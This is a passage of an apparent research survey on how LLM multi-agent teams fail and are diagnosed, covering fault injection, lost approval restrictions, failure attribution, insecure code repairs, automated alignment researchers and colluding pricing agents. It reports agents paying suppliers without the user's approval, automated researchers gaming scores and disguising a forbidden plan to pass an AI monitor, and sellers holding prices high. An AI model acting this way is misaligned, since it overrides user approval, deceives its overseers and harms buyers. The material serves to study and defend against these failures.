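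### When one agent is faulty

Fault injection shows how well a team copes when one of its agents is unreliable. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) injected faults in two ways. In one, a language model rewrote an agent's instructions so that the agent still did its job but introduced mistakes that were hard to notice. In the other, software intercepted the agent's messages and, by default, replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The other agents did not know about the faults.

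They tested six existing systems with three kinds of structure.

| Structure | Example | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Two agents debate and a third judges | 5.5% |
| Flat | Two agents revise an answer together | 10.5% |
| Linear | An analyst, a programmer and a tester work in turn | 23.7% |

The task mattered about as much as the structure. Performance fell by 22.6% in programming, 9.9% in mathematics, 5.4% in judging texts and 4.7% in translation. Programming may have suffered most because one wrong line can break a program, while a wrong word may hardly affect a translation's score.

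Topology is probably not the only reason hierarchies did better. In the debate, the judge also saw an answer from a healthy agent that had worked on the same problem. In the linear example, the faulty agent was the only programmer, and a second one might also have protected that team without any change to the chain of command.

The rewritten instructions did more harm to teams that used a more capable model, reducing performance by 18.2% with GPT-4o and 11.4% with GPT-3.5. GPT-4o was better at following an order to make subtle mistakes. Both models are now old, but in the later experiment GPT-5 also followed a bad instruction more closely than an older model did.

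Huang and colleagues then told every agent to challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. In the best case, the two remedies together recovered 96.4% of the lost performance. But the inspector intercepts messages where the software had inserted the errors, so it suits this fault unusually well. It would have less evidence of a problem if an agent left out a fact that no other agent knew.

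Newer benchmarks follow a planted fault through the whole team. Pan and colleagues describe one from 2026, OrchestraBench, which records how far the fault spreads. They argue that measuring how often errors spread in real use requires records that link each failure to the quality of the handoffs, the checks, the topology and later repairs.

### When permissions get lost

A team can also do harm when nobody has planted a fault and every agent is trying to help. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some work but requires approval for other actions. In one task, the agents must check payments to suppliers and prepare them as a batch, but must not pay anyone until the user approves. The agents have access to the tool that issues the payments as well as the tools for preparing them.

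Xu and colleagues compared a single agent, networks of two to eight peers, and hierarchies with one to three levels of supervisors. In the hierarchies, supervisors divided the work and only the agents at the bottom used the tools. Fixed rules checked every tool call, so the count of forbidden actions did not depend on another model's judgment.

Agents took a forbidden action in 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervisors and in 19.8% with three. The share of tasks in which they completed all the required work was 4.6 percentage points higher with three levels. Agents in peer networks took forbidden actions in less than 1% of tasks, but completed only about 86%.

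A test of task success would favour the three-level hierarchy. The task still counts as complete if the team prepares the batch and then pays the suppliers, and the final answer might not mention the payment. To find the violation, testers have to list what the agents must not do and check every tool call against that list. They also need to test the whole team, because a single agent with the same tasks and tools took forbidden actions in at most 1% of tasks.

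The restriction disappears the way the departure city did in the Sydney booking. As each supervisor restates the task for the next agent, the goal remains but the restriction becomes weaker or drops out. The worker then has a payment tool and a job that looks unfinished, but no instruction to wait. In some runs the restriction was lost but the worker happened not to act. Xu and colleagues record these as near misses, which a count of harmful actions would leave out.

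Pan and colleagues call this problem long-path failure. But deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, and Xu and colleagues caution against attributing the effect to depth alone. The number of agents alone probably doesn't explain it either, since networks of eight peers behaved much like networks of two.

Xu and colleagues' comparison suggests that both coordination and model strength affect the failure, although they conclude that it comes from coordination and not model strength. A team with a strong lead agent and weaker workers took forbidden actions in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% for a team that used the strong model throughout. Stronger workers may be better at noticing, without being told, that an action needs approval.

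One successful repair added a separate check that compared each tool call with the user's original request before the call ran. This reduced forbidden actions in all six model configurations and lowered task completion by 1.6 points overall. A second design attached a record of permissions to the task, which each agent could narrow but not widen. It blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the work required, and task completion fell by as much as 36.3 points. In effect, the check uses the original request to recover information that the handoffs may have lost, whereas the permission record still depends on every handoff.

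Hierarchies thus did best in the experiment with faulty agents and worst in the one on preserving permissions. These results are compatible because the hierarchies worked differently. In the debate that Huang and colleagues tested, the agent at the top compared several answers to one question. The supervisors in *MasDrift* split up a job and passed on their own versions of the instructions. An engineer who knows only that a system is hierarchical can't tell which result to expect.

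### When agents give way to one another

Debate can correct mistakes, but agents may also abandon a good answer because the others disagree. Suppose three agents estimate the chance of an event at 90%, 50% and 50%, and the event happens. Their separate forecasts average 63%. If they have to agree on one forecast and the best-informed agent gives way, the team's forecast is 50%.

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) compared these ways of combining answers on 100 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with the same tools and no web search. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores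 are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

Averaging three separate forecasts gave a score of 0.159, where lower is better. Two rounds of debate gave 0.170, at more than twice the cost. The worst score, 0.181, came from agents that revised their forecasts until they were within five percentage points of each other, for at most three rounds. This order is consistent with agents giving way too easily, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

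Pitre and colleagues found more direct evidence in debates between agents, who sometimes overrode a correct minority and became less accurate on ethical questions after discussion. Yet discussion helped on most of the other questions, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment debate was the best arrangement for web research. This is probably because agents searching the web find different evidence that they can share, whereas the forecasting agents all had access to the same market data.

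The simplest remedy is to collect every agent's answer before any agent sees the others', then average or count the answers. The forecasting results suggest that this can also save money, but it doesn't help if all the agents make the same error. Another option is to tell agents to challenge one another. Huang and colleagues tested this on mistakes they had planted, not on agents that gave up correct answers.

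### Can engineers predict the failures?

If each design had a characteristic pattern of failure, engineers could choose among designs before building anything. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested this idea by publishing a prediction for each of five designs before the experiment. They split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

The uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is high if, for example, events that the team calls 80% likely happen only 60% of the time. Resolution is high if the team's forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. Two designs can have the same total score but fail differently, one through overconfidence and the other through low resolution.

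| Design | Predicted calibration error | Measured | Predicted resolution | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, averaged | Medium | 0.020 | High | 0.110 |
| Debate | Falls with each round | 0.020 | Falls with each round | 0.100 |
| Orchestrator and specialists | Low | 0.025 | Medium | 0.112 |
| Pipeline of three stages | Depends on first stage | 0.013 | Depends on first stage | 0.109 |
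| Revision until agreement | Very low | 0.026 | Very low | 0.094 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov count three of the five predictions as upheld, which is generous. Agents that had to agree did have the lowest resolution, but they also had the highest calibration error. The prediction was that their calibration error would be very low, at least relative to the answer they converged on. The prediction for the pipeline fits almost any result, since a good score can be explained by the first stage working and a bad score by it failing. The prediction that an orchestrator would improve calibration was wrong.

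With only 100 questions, even the correct predictions could be luck. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take about 500 questions to confirm that forced agreement does worse than the other designs, and up to 2,500 to separate most of the rest. None of the designs did better than the market price, which scored 0.152. The experiment also had no single agent for comparison, so it can't show whether any team was worth its cost.

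Kim and colleagues tried to predict success with a formula based on the model, the task and measurements of how each team coordinates. On combinations held out from the fitting, it identified the best arrangement 87% of the time. But the coordination measurements added little to its predictions of the success rate. The full formula explained 37% of the variation in held-out results, compared with 36% for a version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents.

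The formula also failed for newer models. It predicted that a hybrid team would do best at web research with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, but another arrangement did better with each model. Engineers can foresee some broad patterns, such as worse performance when a sequential task is divided, but for now they have to test actual teams to find the best design.

### What designers can change, and what these tests leave out

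Several of these failures have practical remedies. Developers can first try a single agent with the team's budget, and divide the work only if a team does better. They can check consequential actions against the user's original request, give an important step to more than one agent, and collect each agent's opinion before the agents discuss. These are ordinary design decisions, but researchers had to compare whole teams to learn that they mattered.

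None of these experiments combined all the remedies in one system, and the remedies may interfere with each other. An inspector that rewrites messages to correct errors could also drop a restriction from them. Extra workers need instructions, which means more handoffs. A team that passes separate tests for faulty agents and for lost permissions could still fail when both problems occur together.

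The tasks in all these experiments were also short and bounded. The financial questions would take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. Such tests can't show what happens when agents share files for months, learn from earlier exchanges or keep working while somebody replaces the model behind one of them. A small error in a shared record might do no harm within one task but affect hundreds of later ones.

The experimenters also controlled every agent and gave each team one shared goal, so the tests did not include agents with different owners or conflicting goals. A better handoff may not be enough for those agents.

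## Experiments on AI systems that find and repair faults

After a run fails, somebody has to notice the failure, locate its cause, repair it and confirm that the repair works. The records of agent teams are long, so developers would like AI systems to do much of this work. In experiments so far, success at one stage has not reliably predicted success at the next. Language models often identify the agent responsible for a failure but are much worse at finding the step where it went wrong. Coding agents write repairs that pass every test but still leave a security hole. Yet a group of automated researchers repaired faults in language models without having to locate a cause.

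### Locating the decisive error

Failure attribution means identifying which agent, at which step, caused a failed run. In the Sydney booking, an engineer could blame the chatbot for leaving out the departure city or the booking agent for guessing it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, settle such cases with a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. They take a failed run, replace one agent's mistake at step t with a correct action, and ask how the run would then have ended. With Z = 1 for failure and Z = 0 for success, the mistake is decisive if

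Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at step t) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause. If the chatbot had passed on the departure city, the booking agent would not have had to guess, so the chatbot's message is the decisive error.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 systems. The tasks are practical questions that require agents to search the web or work with files. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes on each. When an agent had failed to find something online, for example, the experts had to visit the websites themselves to check whether the information was there.

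Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o search each record for the mistake in three ways: reading the whole record at once, reading one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. The table averages the results over short and long runs, and over tests where GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
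|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's abstract attributes both 53.5% and 14.2% to "the best method", but the two figures come from different methods. Reading the whole run helps a model compare the agents, though the model can easily miss a single bad step in a long text. On the longest runs (93 to 130 steps), all three methods almost never found the right step.

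Imprecise answers can still be useful. Part of the benchmark comes from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs specialised agents. When GPT-4o read the whole record of a Magentic-One run, it came within five steps of the decisive error 43% of the time, which would narrow an engineer's search. All three methods also identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of Magentic-One's failures, as the experts did. An engineer deciding what to improve next may need that overall pattern more than the exact step in one run.

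### Fuller records and newer models

Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not all of the input the agent was responding to. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this makes at least 21% of the benchmark's failures impossible to attribute reliably. They built their own benchmark, TraceElephant, which also records each agent's instructions, the messages it received and the design of the system. It contains 220 failures from three systems. One of these systems, the source of 44 failures, is a single agent that repairs software. The benchmark treats that agent's planning and tool-using modules as separate components.

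Their main method let GPT-4o look through a record and open individual steps as needed.

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs and the correct answer | 54% | 17% |
| Full record and the correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record without the correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |

Recording the inputs and the system's design raised accuracy on the step by about three-quarters. Better logging is an ordinary engineering measure, and here it helped more than knowing the correct answer.

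Chen, Wang and colleagues also tried re-running the systems. The program chose up to three suspect steps, replayed the run up to each one, changed the input to prevent the suspected mistake, and observed the next three steps. Accuracy in identifying the faulty step rose only from 30.3% to 33.3% when the program was given the correct answer, and from 26.1% to 27.6% when it was not.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, the method located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. An orchestrator's bad plan can look reasonable until the work based on it fails much later. A mistake in the last third more often leaves direct evidence, such as conflicting information.

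Newer models do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models from 2026 on Who&When. The table shows how often each found the right step. Short runs average 9 steps and long ones 29. The GPT-4o figures come from the test by Zhang and colleagues in which the model read one step at a time.

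| Model | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15–26% | 7–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |

The reported percentages are consistent with a test on only 63 short and 28 long runs, so the gap between 25% and 39% on long runs comes from only four runs. The improvement over GPT-4o is too large to dismiss as a difference of a few runs. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long runs. Zheng and colleagues describe the newest models as only modestly better on long runs than small open models, but no small model in that comparison found the right step more than 11% of the time. Still, every model missed the decisive step in most of the long runs.

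Zheng and colleagues think models may recognise more than they report. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of seven small models as each read the record of a failed run. With the best of three prompts, Qwen 7B named the faulty step in 14% of short runs, while the classifier found it in 48%. Qwen's own score rose to 30% when they strengthened the link between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the step and the parts that produced the answer. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, which had learned from labelled failures while the prompted model had not, so part of the gap may reflect that training rather than hidden knowledge.

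Specialised methods have multiplied, and *RecordRoute* (2026) cites more than a dozen papers on the problem. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how an error spreads through a run, and reports the best accuracy in finding the step among the methods it compares. But every method in that comparison was markedly worse at finding the step than at finding the agent.

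### When no single step is decisive

The experts who labelled these benchmarks found the task difficult too. In Who&When, they were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels, and they had to discuss some of those cases to reach agreement. For TraceElephant, three people first labelled failures independently, and Chen, Wang and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The final labels in both benchmarks are unanimous, but some depend on a discussion that another group might have settled differently, so a program that disagrees with such a label is not always wrong.

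The benchmarks also define the cause of a failure differently. TraceElephant assigns a failure to the earliest point at which it becomes inevitable. Suppose an agent invents a fact and a verifier is supposed to catch such errors. The run can still succeed until the verifier misses the error, so TraceElephant attributes the failure to the verifier. Who&When would normally attribute it to the agent that invented the fact. An engineer could repair either the agent or the verifier, and neither definition shows which repair would take less work or prevent more failures.

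Some failures have no single step whose correction alone would have prevented them. Suppose the Sydney booking has two separate mistakes: the flight leaves from the wrong city, and the hotel agent later reserves the wrong week. Correcting only one of them still leaves the contractor with a useless trip. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the steps after the corrected one are also corrected. The flight then counts as the decisive error, although correcting it would have saved the trip only if the hotel agent had also reserved the right week.

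The definition fits the two booksellers even less well. Each program followed its own rule every day, so no step was a mistake. If somebody had reset bordeebook's price to $100 in the middle of the spiral, profnath would have set its price to $99.83, bordeebook would have raised its own to $126.84, and the rise would have started again. Changing either seller's multiplier or setting a maximum price would have stopped the rise. These repairs change the design and therefore every later step. Since several of them would have worked, there is no single cause to find. The failure was still easy to repair, which shows that engineers can sometimes prevent a structural failure even when failure attribution gives them no useful answer.

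Chen, Wang and colleagues had a similar difficulty. They watched only three steps after each intervention because they had found that many failures came from "systemic design issues", so even a good correction might not save the whole task. This supports the structural position, but they do not report how many failures were of this kind. Neither their benchmark nor Who&When can be used to count these failures, because annotators had to name one component and one step for every failure.

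*DCFA* (2026) argues that a decisive error is the most useful point for a repair, and contrasts this focus with benchmarks that label every error in a run. For failures with several causes, a full list may be more useful, since an engineer can look for a change that removes several at once. *BLADE* (2026) tests attribution on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose runs come from a system with an orchestrator, a debate and a pipeline. Some of its failures are natural and others are planted. Planted errors have known locations, which avoids disagreements between annotators, but they leave out faults that have no specific location.

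### Testing a diagnosis

Engineers can test a diagnosis by acting on it, rather than by checking whether it matches an expert's label. *DoVer* (2025) describes a system that does this automatically. The system proposes a cause, changes the run at that point and runs the agents again to see whether the task now succeeds or at least gets further. If the change works, the engineer has evidence for the diagnosis and a start on the repair.

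One successful re-run is weak evidence that a repair worked, because language models behave partly at random. If 30% of failed runs would succeed on a second attempt with no change, then about 30% of useless repairs would appear to work the first time. Engineers can allow for this by comparing several runs with the repair to several without it.

*DoVer* also requires the ability to restart a run from a saved point. Adding that ability took considerable work in two of the systems tested, and it would be harder where several agents act at the same time. The tests covered web research and mathematics, with teams of agents that worked in sequence or under an orchestrator. Runs that take real actions are also harder to replay safely. The travel service can repeat a flight search any number of times, but if a run has already bought a ticket, an engineer needs a simulated airline to replay it safely.

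### Outside evidence and self-review

Both attribution benchmarks contain only failed runs, so they test how well a model can locate a mistake in a run already known to have failed. They don't measure how often the model would notice a failure by itself or raise a false alarm about a successful run.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 paper by Jie Huang and others, argued that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Models have improved a great deal since then, but it is still useful to distinguish self-review from outside evidence. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, a test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one, and a proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. None of these checks depends on the model's own assessment of its work.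 A model that re-reads its answer may repeat the misunderstanding that produced it, and a second model checking the answer may share that misunderstanding because models tend to make correlated errors.

The overclaiming and poor checking in the records of failed runs showed that newer models still can't reliably review their own work. The remedy Sebin and colleagues recommended for those failures, requiring evidence before an agent can finish, is an outside check.

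Outside checks cover only the properties people choose to check. For example, a proof that a program sorts a list correctly doesn't show that it keeps the list private. Tests have the same weakness, and people usually use tests to judge AI systems that repair code.

### Repairs that pass the tests

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, studied repairs that look successful but are insecure. They gave 150 security tasks to seven coding systems (four teams of agents and three single agents), all running on GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable runs. When code passed the functional tests, the researchers scanned it for known security weaknesses and scored how easily someone might exploit it. The scans and scores flagged 252 repairs, and manual review confirmed 170 of them as silent failures.

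In one example, a program built a system command from user-supplied text, which would let an attacker add commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless text, so the repair passed.

| Kind of silent failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary defence is missing | 82 | 48% |
| The repair introduces a new vulnerability | 52 | 31% |
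| A defence exists but can be bypassed | 36 | 21% |

The researchers rated 22 of the cases as critical. They scored weak defences as easier to exploit, on average, than missing ones. A weak defence can also mislead a reviewer, who sees a check in the code and assumes the problem is solved.

Bai and colleagues traced each defect to the first agent whose output revealed it. In one team, a planner divided a task into reading a file and formatting the response, but did not mention that users must be kept out of other folders. The engineer agent implemented the plan as written, and the reviewer approved the program after checking that it worked. The omission is much like the lost instruction in *MasDrift*, except that here the planner never wrote the restriction down.

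The teams produced 115 of the 170 silent failures. In 87 of these, the defect first appeared in a plan or design and a reviewer then let it through. In another 20, the defect arose while an agent was writing the code, and no reviewer took part. These figures don't measure how often reviewers succeed, because code whose defect was caught and fixed would not be in this collection.

The study also shows how the rules of the two attribution benchmarks can give different causes for the same real failure. Under Who&When's rule, the planner caused the failure in the file-reading program, because a better plan would have prevented it. Under TraceElephant's rule, the reviewer caused it if checking security was part of the reviewer's job. Otherwise, the failure came from how the developers had divided the responsibilities. The most direct repair would be to add a security requirement to the plan and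 make somebody responsible for checking it.

Teams left a silent failure in roughly 19% of their runs and single agents in roughly 12%. Much of the difference came from new vulnerabilities. ChatDev and MetaGPT, the two teams that imitate software companies, often produced configuration files and other material that the task did not require. Some of these files were insecure, and the tests did not cover them. Systems with more roles produced more output to check, although the systems also differed in other ways.

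On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven systems left the same type of vulnerability, and these cases account for 107 of the 170 silent failures. Changing the team's structure was evidently not enough to avoid them. The systems shared the same model, tasks and prompts, any of which may be the cause, and Bai and colleagues do not claim to separate these explanations.

The results can't be used to estimate how often current systems write insecure repairs, because GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, all the tasks were in Python, and the researchers chose later tasks partly to explore patterns they had already seen. The results also leave out any defects that the scans and scores missed.

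Ordinary security tools would nevertheless have helped. Automatic checks flagged every confirmed case, but they also raised 82 false alarms, about one warning in three. In 42 cases, the agent had kept a dangerous call that was already in the code, and Bai and colleagues suggest that fixed rules for replacing such calls could prevent many of these cases. The reviewers' poor record therefore supports adding a different kind of check and applying it to every file the team produces.

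### Repair by trial and error

The strongest recent evidence for automated repair comes from work on alignment failures, in which a model behaves in ways its developers do not want, such as deceiving people. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that retrained models to reduce problems such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later tested the idea on ten alignment failures in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* and reduced all of them.

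Their system is itself a team of agents. For each alignment failure, four agents surveyed the research literature. Five automated researchers, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a way to retrain a small model, described the method in a short paper and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the researcher trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The researchers shared their findings in a forum and could build on one another's code.

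The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The system combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers), so that the researchers could not succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting another. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 53%. The system also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

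Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the repairs on a benchmark that the automated researchers never saw, and the top method for each of the ten failures also improved the score there. The repairs also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and almost always in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. These checks mattered because methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalise.

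The size of the improvement varied. According to a summary by Anthropic, the company whose fellowship programme supported the work, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception. On sycophancy, two runs of the complete system closed 23% and 29%. The first version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which describes the results more accurately.

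The comparison with human researchers needs similar care. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours to develop each one. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic's summary reports 20% for the human researchers. The human researchers could not see their results and revise their ideas, whereas the automated researchers could try repeatedly. The automated result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, and add that their participants may not represent the strongest researchers in the field.

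A monitor that read the automated researchers' records afterwards flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the researcher resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. Others copied the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one flagged method ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8 also confirmed which flagged cases were cheating, so the count could omit tricks that this model doesn't recognise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that the automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

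They also tried the method on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on it. The best set raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The score covers only the ten chosen failures, so it does not show that such training could replace the rest of Anthropic's process.

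To achieve this, the automated researchers needed a score for deception, an easy way to try a repair and a check for side effects. They did not have to solve the attribution problem by finding the event in training that had made a model deceptive. Engineers who have these three things can repair a fault without understanding its cause.

All ten faults were habits of a single model that testers could measure in that model alone. The experiment therefore shows that AI systems can repair certain component faults, but leaves open whether they can repair structural failures. A similar search could work on a team if there were a good way to score the team's failures. *MasDrift*, for example, uses fixed rules to count how often a team takes actions the user has not approved. An automated researcher could try different handoffs, permissions and structures, and keep those that reduced the count without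 leaving more work unfinished.

The search would be slower for failures that take a long time to appear. About 150 methods could be tested within two days because each needed only half an hour of training and a quick evaluation. If a failure emerged only after agents had worked together for two days, five researchers with one test system each could complete only five tests in that time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect this problem with failures that arise during long agentic work. They also point out that an automated researcher has nothing to measure improvement against if nobody has discovered the failure or built a benchmark for it.

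## Simulated markets and live trials with many interacting agents

In most of the experiments so far, one group controlled every agent and wanted the agents to succeed together. When agents serve different people, the first step of the engineering cycle becomes harder, because those people may not agree on what counts as a failure. For example, a seller wants a high price and a buyer wants a low one. Neither can write the specification for both agents or test the pair before they meet, and Reid and colleagues point out that neither can change the whole system alone. Each agent may then do what its user asked while the joint result harms somebody else.

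Researchers have studied interacting AI agents in simulated markets, which they can rerun many times, and in a live trial with real email accounts and computers.

### Two sellers that cannot talk

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing sellers a GPT-4 agent that set its prices for 300 rounds. After each round, an agent received both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. It was not told how demand responded to price or that its rival was a program, and it could not send messages. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the rival.

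Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price, was 1.47. The monopoly price, which an owner of both firms would have charged, was 1.92.

Fish and colleagues did 21 runs with each of two versions of the agent's instructions. The first version included an instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability, and the second included a reminder that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices settled above the competitive level with both versions. They averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds with the second version and were substantially higher with the first, exceeding the monopoly price in some runs. The sellers' combined profit with the first version came close to a monopolist's.

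A small table shows why an agent might keep its price high. Suppose each seller can choose only between the competitive and the monopoly price. The demand formula from the experiment then gives a seller these profits per round:

| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.47 | 22.29 | 36.79 |
| Seller charges 1.92 | 11.80 | 33.75 |

In a single round, the low price earns more whatever the rival does, but over many rounds the rival can retaliate. A seller that undercuts a rival charging 1.92 gains about 3 in the first round. If the rival then drops its price to 1.47 permanently, both earn 22.29, and the seller is more than 11 worse off in every later round. An agent that expects retaliation and cares about long-run profit will therefore keep the high price. At that price, buyers pay 31% more per unit than at the competitive price and buy 23% fewer units.

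Testing each agent alone would not reveal this. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it had done best in a trial with no competitor, so it had already passed one such test. Another test could pit the agent against a rival that always charges 1.92. The most profitable response is a lower price, about 1.66, so a good agent would undercut the rival and appear to compete. Asking the model doesn't help either, since ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a merchant into collusion.

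Testers can find the problem by putting two agents in one market. But neither seller has much reason to run that test, since each agent meets its seller's specification and is earning its owner more money. The buyers bear the cost, but they can't run the test themselves because they have no access to either agent.

### Why the prices stayed high

The agents' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid a price war, in which sellers keep undercutting each other. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

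Fish and colleagues tested whether what a model writes affects the price it sets. They returned each simulation to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. Both changes are small compared with the gap between 1.47 and 1.69, so reasoning about price wars seems to be one of several causes.

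The agents also tended to follow each other's prices. Under the first version of the instructions, an agent's price was 0.10 higher on average for each 1 that its rival had charged more in the previous round, controlling for the agent's own previous price. This is consistent with rewarding high prices and punishing low ones, but a correlation can't show that an agent meant to punish a rival.

The agents had no channel except prices, so banning messages between sellers would not have prevented this. More communication may make the problem worse. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Agents can also limit competition without agreeing on a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), simulated firms that sold several products divided the markets among themselves.

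### Which results persisted

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, both at least roughly halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4, so greater capability did not remove the effect. A follow-up study by the same group found the effect to varying degrees in Claude and Gemini models.

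In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used the same market and instructions with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and found a weaker effect. With the first version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second version, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. The first version led to higher prices in both studies that compared the two, but only the other study found high prices under both versions.

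The agents in Garra's study also responded to a rival's previous price, but they responded more strongly with the second version than with the first. Fish and colleagues had found the opposite. Retaliation therefore doesn't fully explain why the first version leads to higher prices.

All these markets were simple. Demand followed a fixed formula or varied only slightly around it, and in the main experiments no new seller could enter. The experiments show that agents can reach high prices without being told to collude, and they partly explain how. We can't infer from them how often this happens in real shops, where products change and people can override the agent.

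### Changing the instructions or the market

Although the wording of the instructions had a large effect, one attempt to lower prices by changing it did little. Fish and colleagues told agents that profit now is preferable to profit later, which should make a perfectly rational seller worry less about future retaliation. The average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents' notes mentioned price wars more often than before, perhaps because the new sentence drew attention to the future.

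Garra tested three other remedies. The first was a warning in the instructions that somebody was monitoring the market. The second was a penalty, which reduced the profit that each agent saw:

profit shown = profit from sales − φ × X

Here X is the seller's accumulated overcharge above the competitive price and φ is the chance of detection, which rises with the average market price. The agents were not told about the penalty and saw only the lower profit. The third remedy added another seller, which set random prices around 1.47.

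To compare the results, Garra used an index of how far prices had moved from the competitive towards the monopoly level:

index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

It is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. GPT-5.2 would score about 0.7. These are Garra's results for DeepSeek with the first version of the instructions:

| Remedy | Average price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
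|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.508 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | 1.325 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The last row uses a different competitive price, 1.38, because an extra seller changes the market. Each remedy had only seven runs, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain, but changing the incentives or the market appears to work better than a warning.

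These are familiar tools of economic regulation, and they worked without anyone having to repair an agent or understand its reasoning. They would be harder to use outside a simulation. Garra could calculate the competitive price from the demand formula, but a regulator would have to estimate it and might fine an honest seller for raising its price when its costs rose. A third seller would need real goods to sell, and part of its effect in the simulation was ordinary competition. Above all, someone would need enough authority over the market to impose these remedies.

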